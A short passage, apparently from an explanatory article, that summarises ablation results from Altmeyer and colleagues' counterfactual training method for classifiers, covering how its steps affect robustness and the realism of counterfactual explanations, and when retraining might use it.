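Altmeyer and colleagues also tested the second and third steps separately. Using only the adversarial step made counterfactuals more realistic on the real tabular data but had mixed results elsewhere. Each step alone improved robustness, and combining them improved it most. The combination did not always produce more realistic counterfactuals than a single step.

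An organisation that can retrain its classifier could use counterfactual training, and early results suggest that using it for only the second half of training also works.
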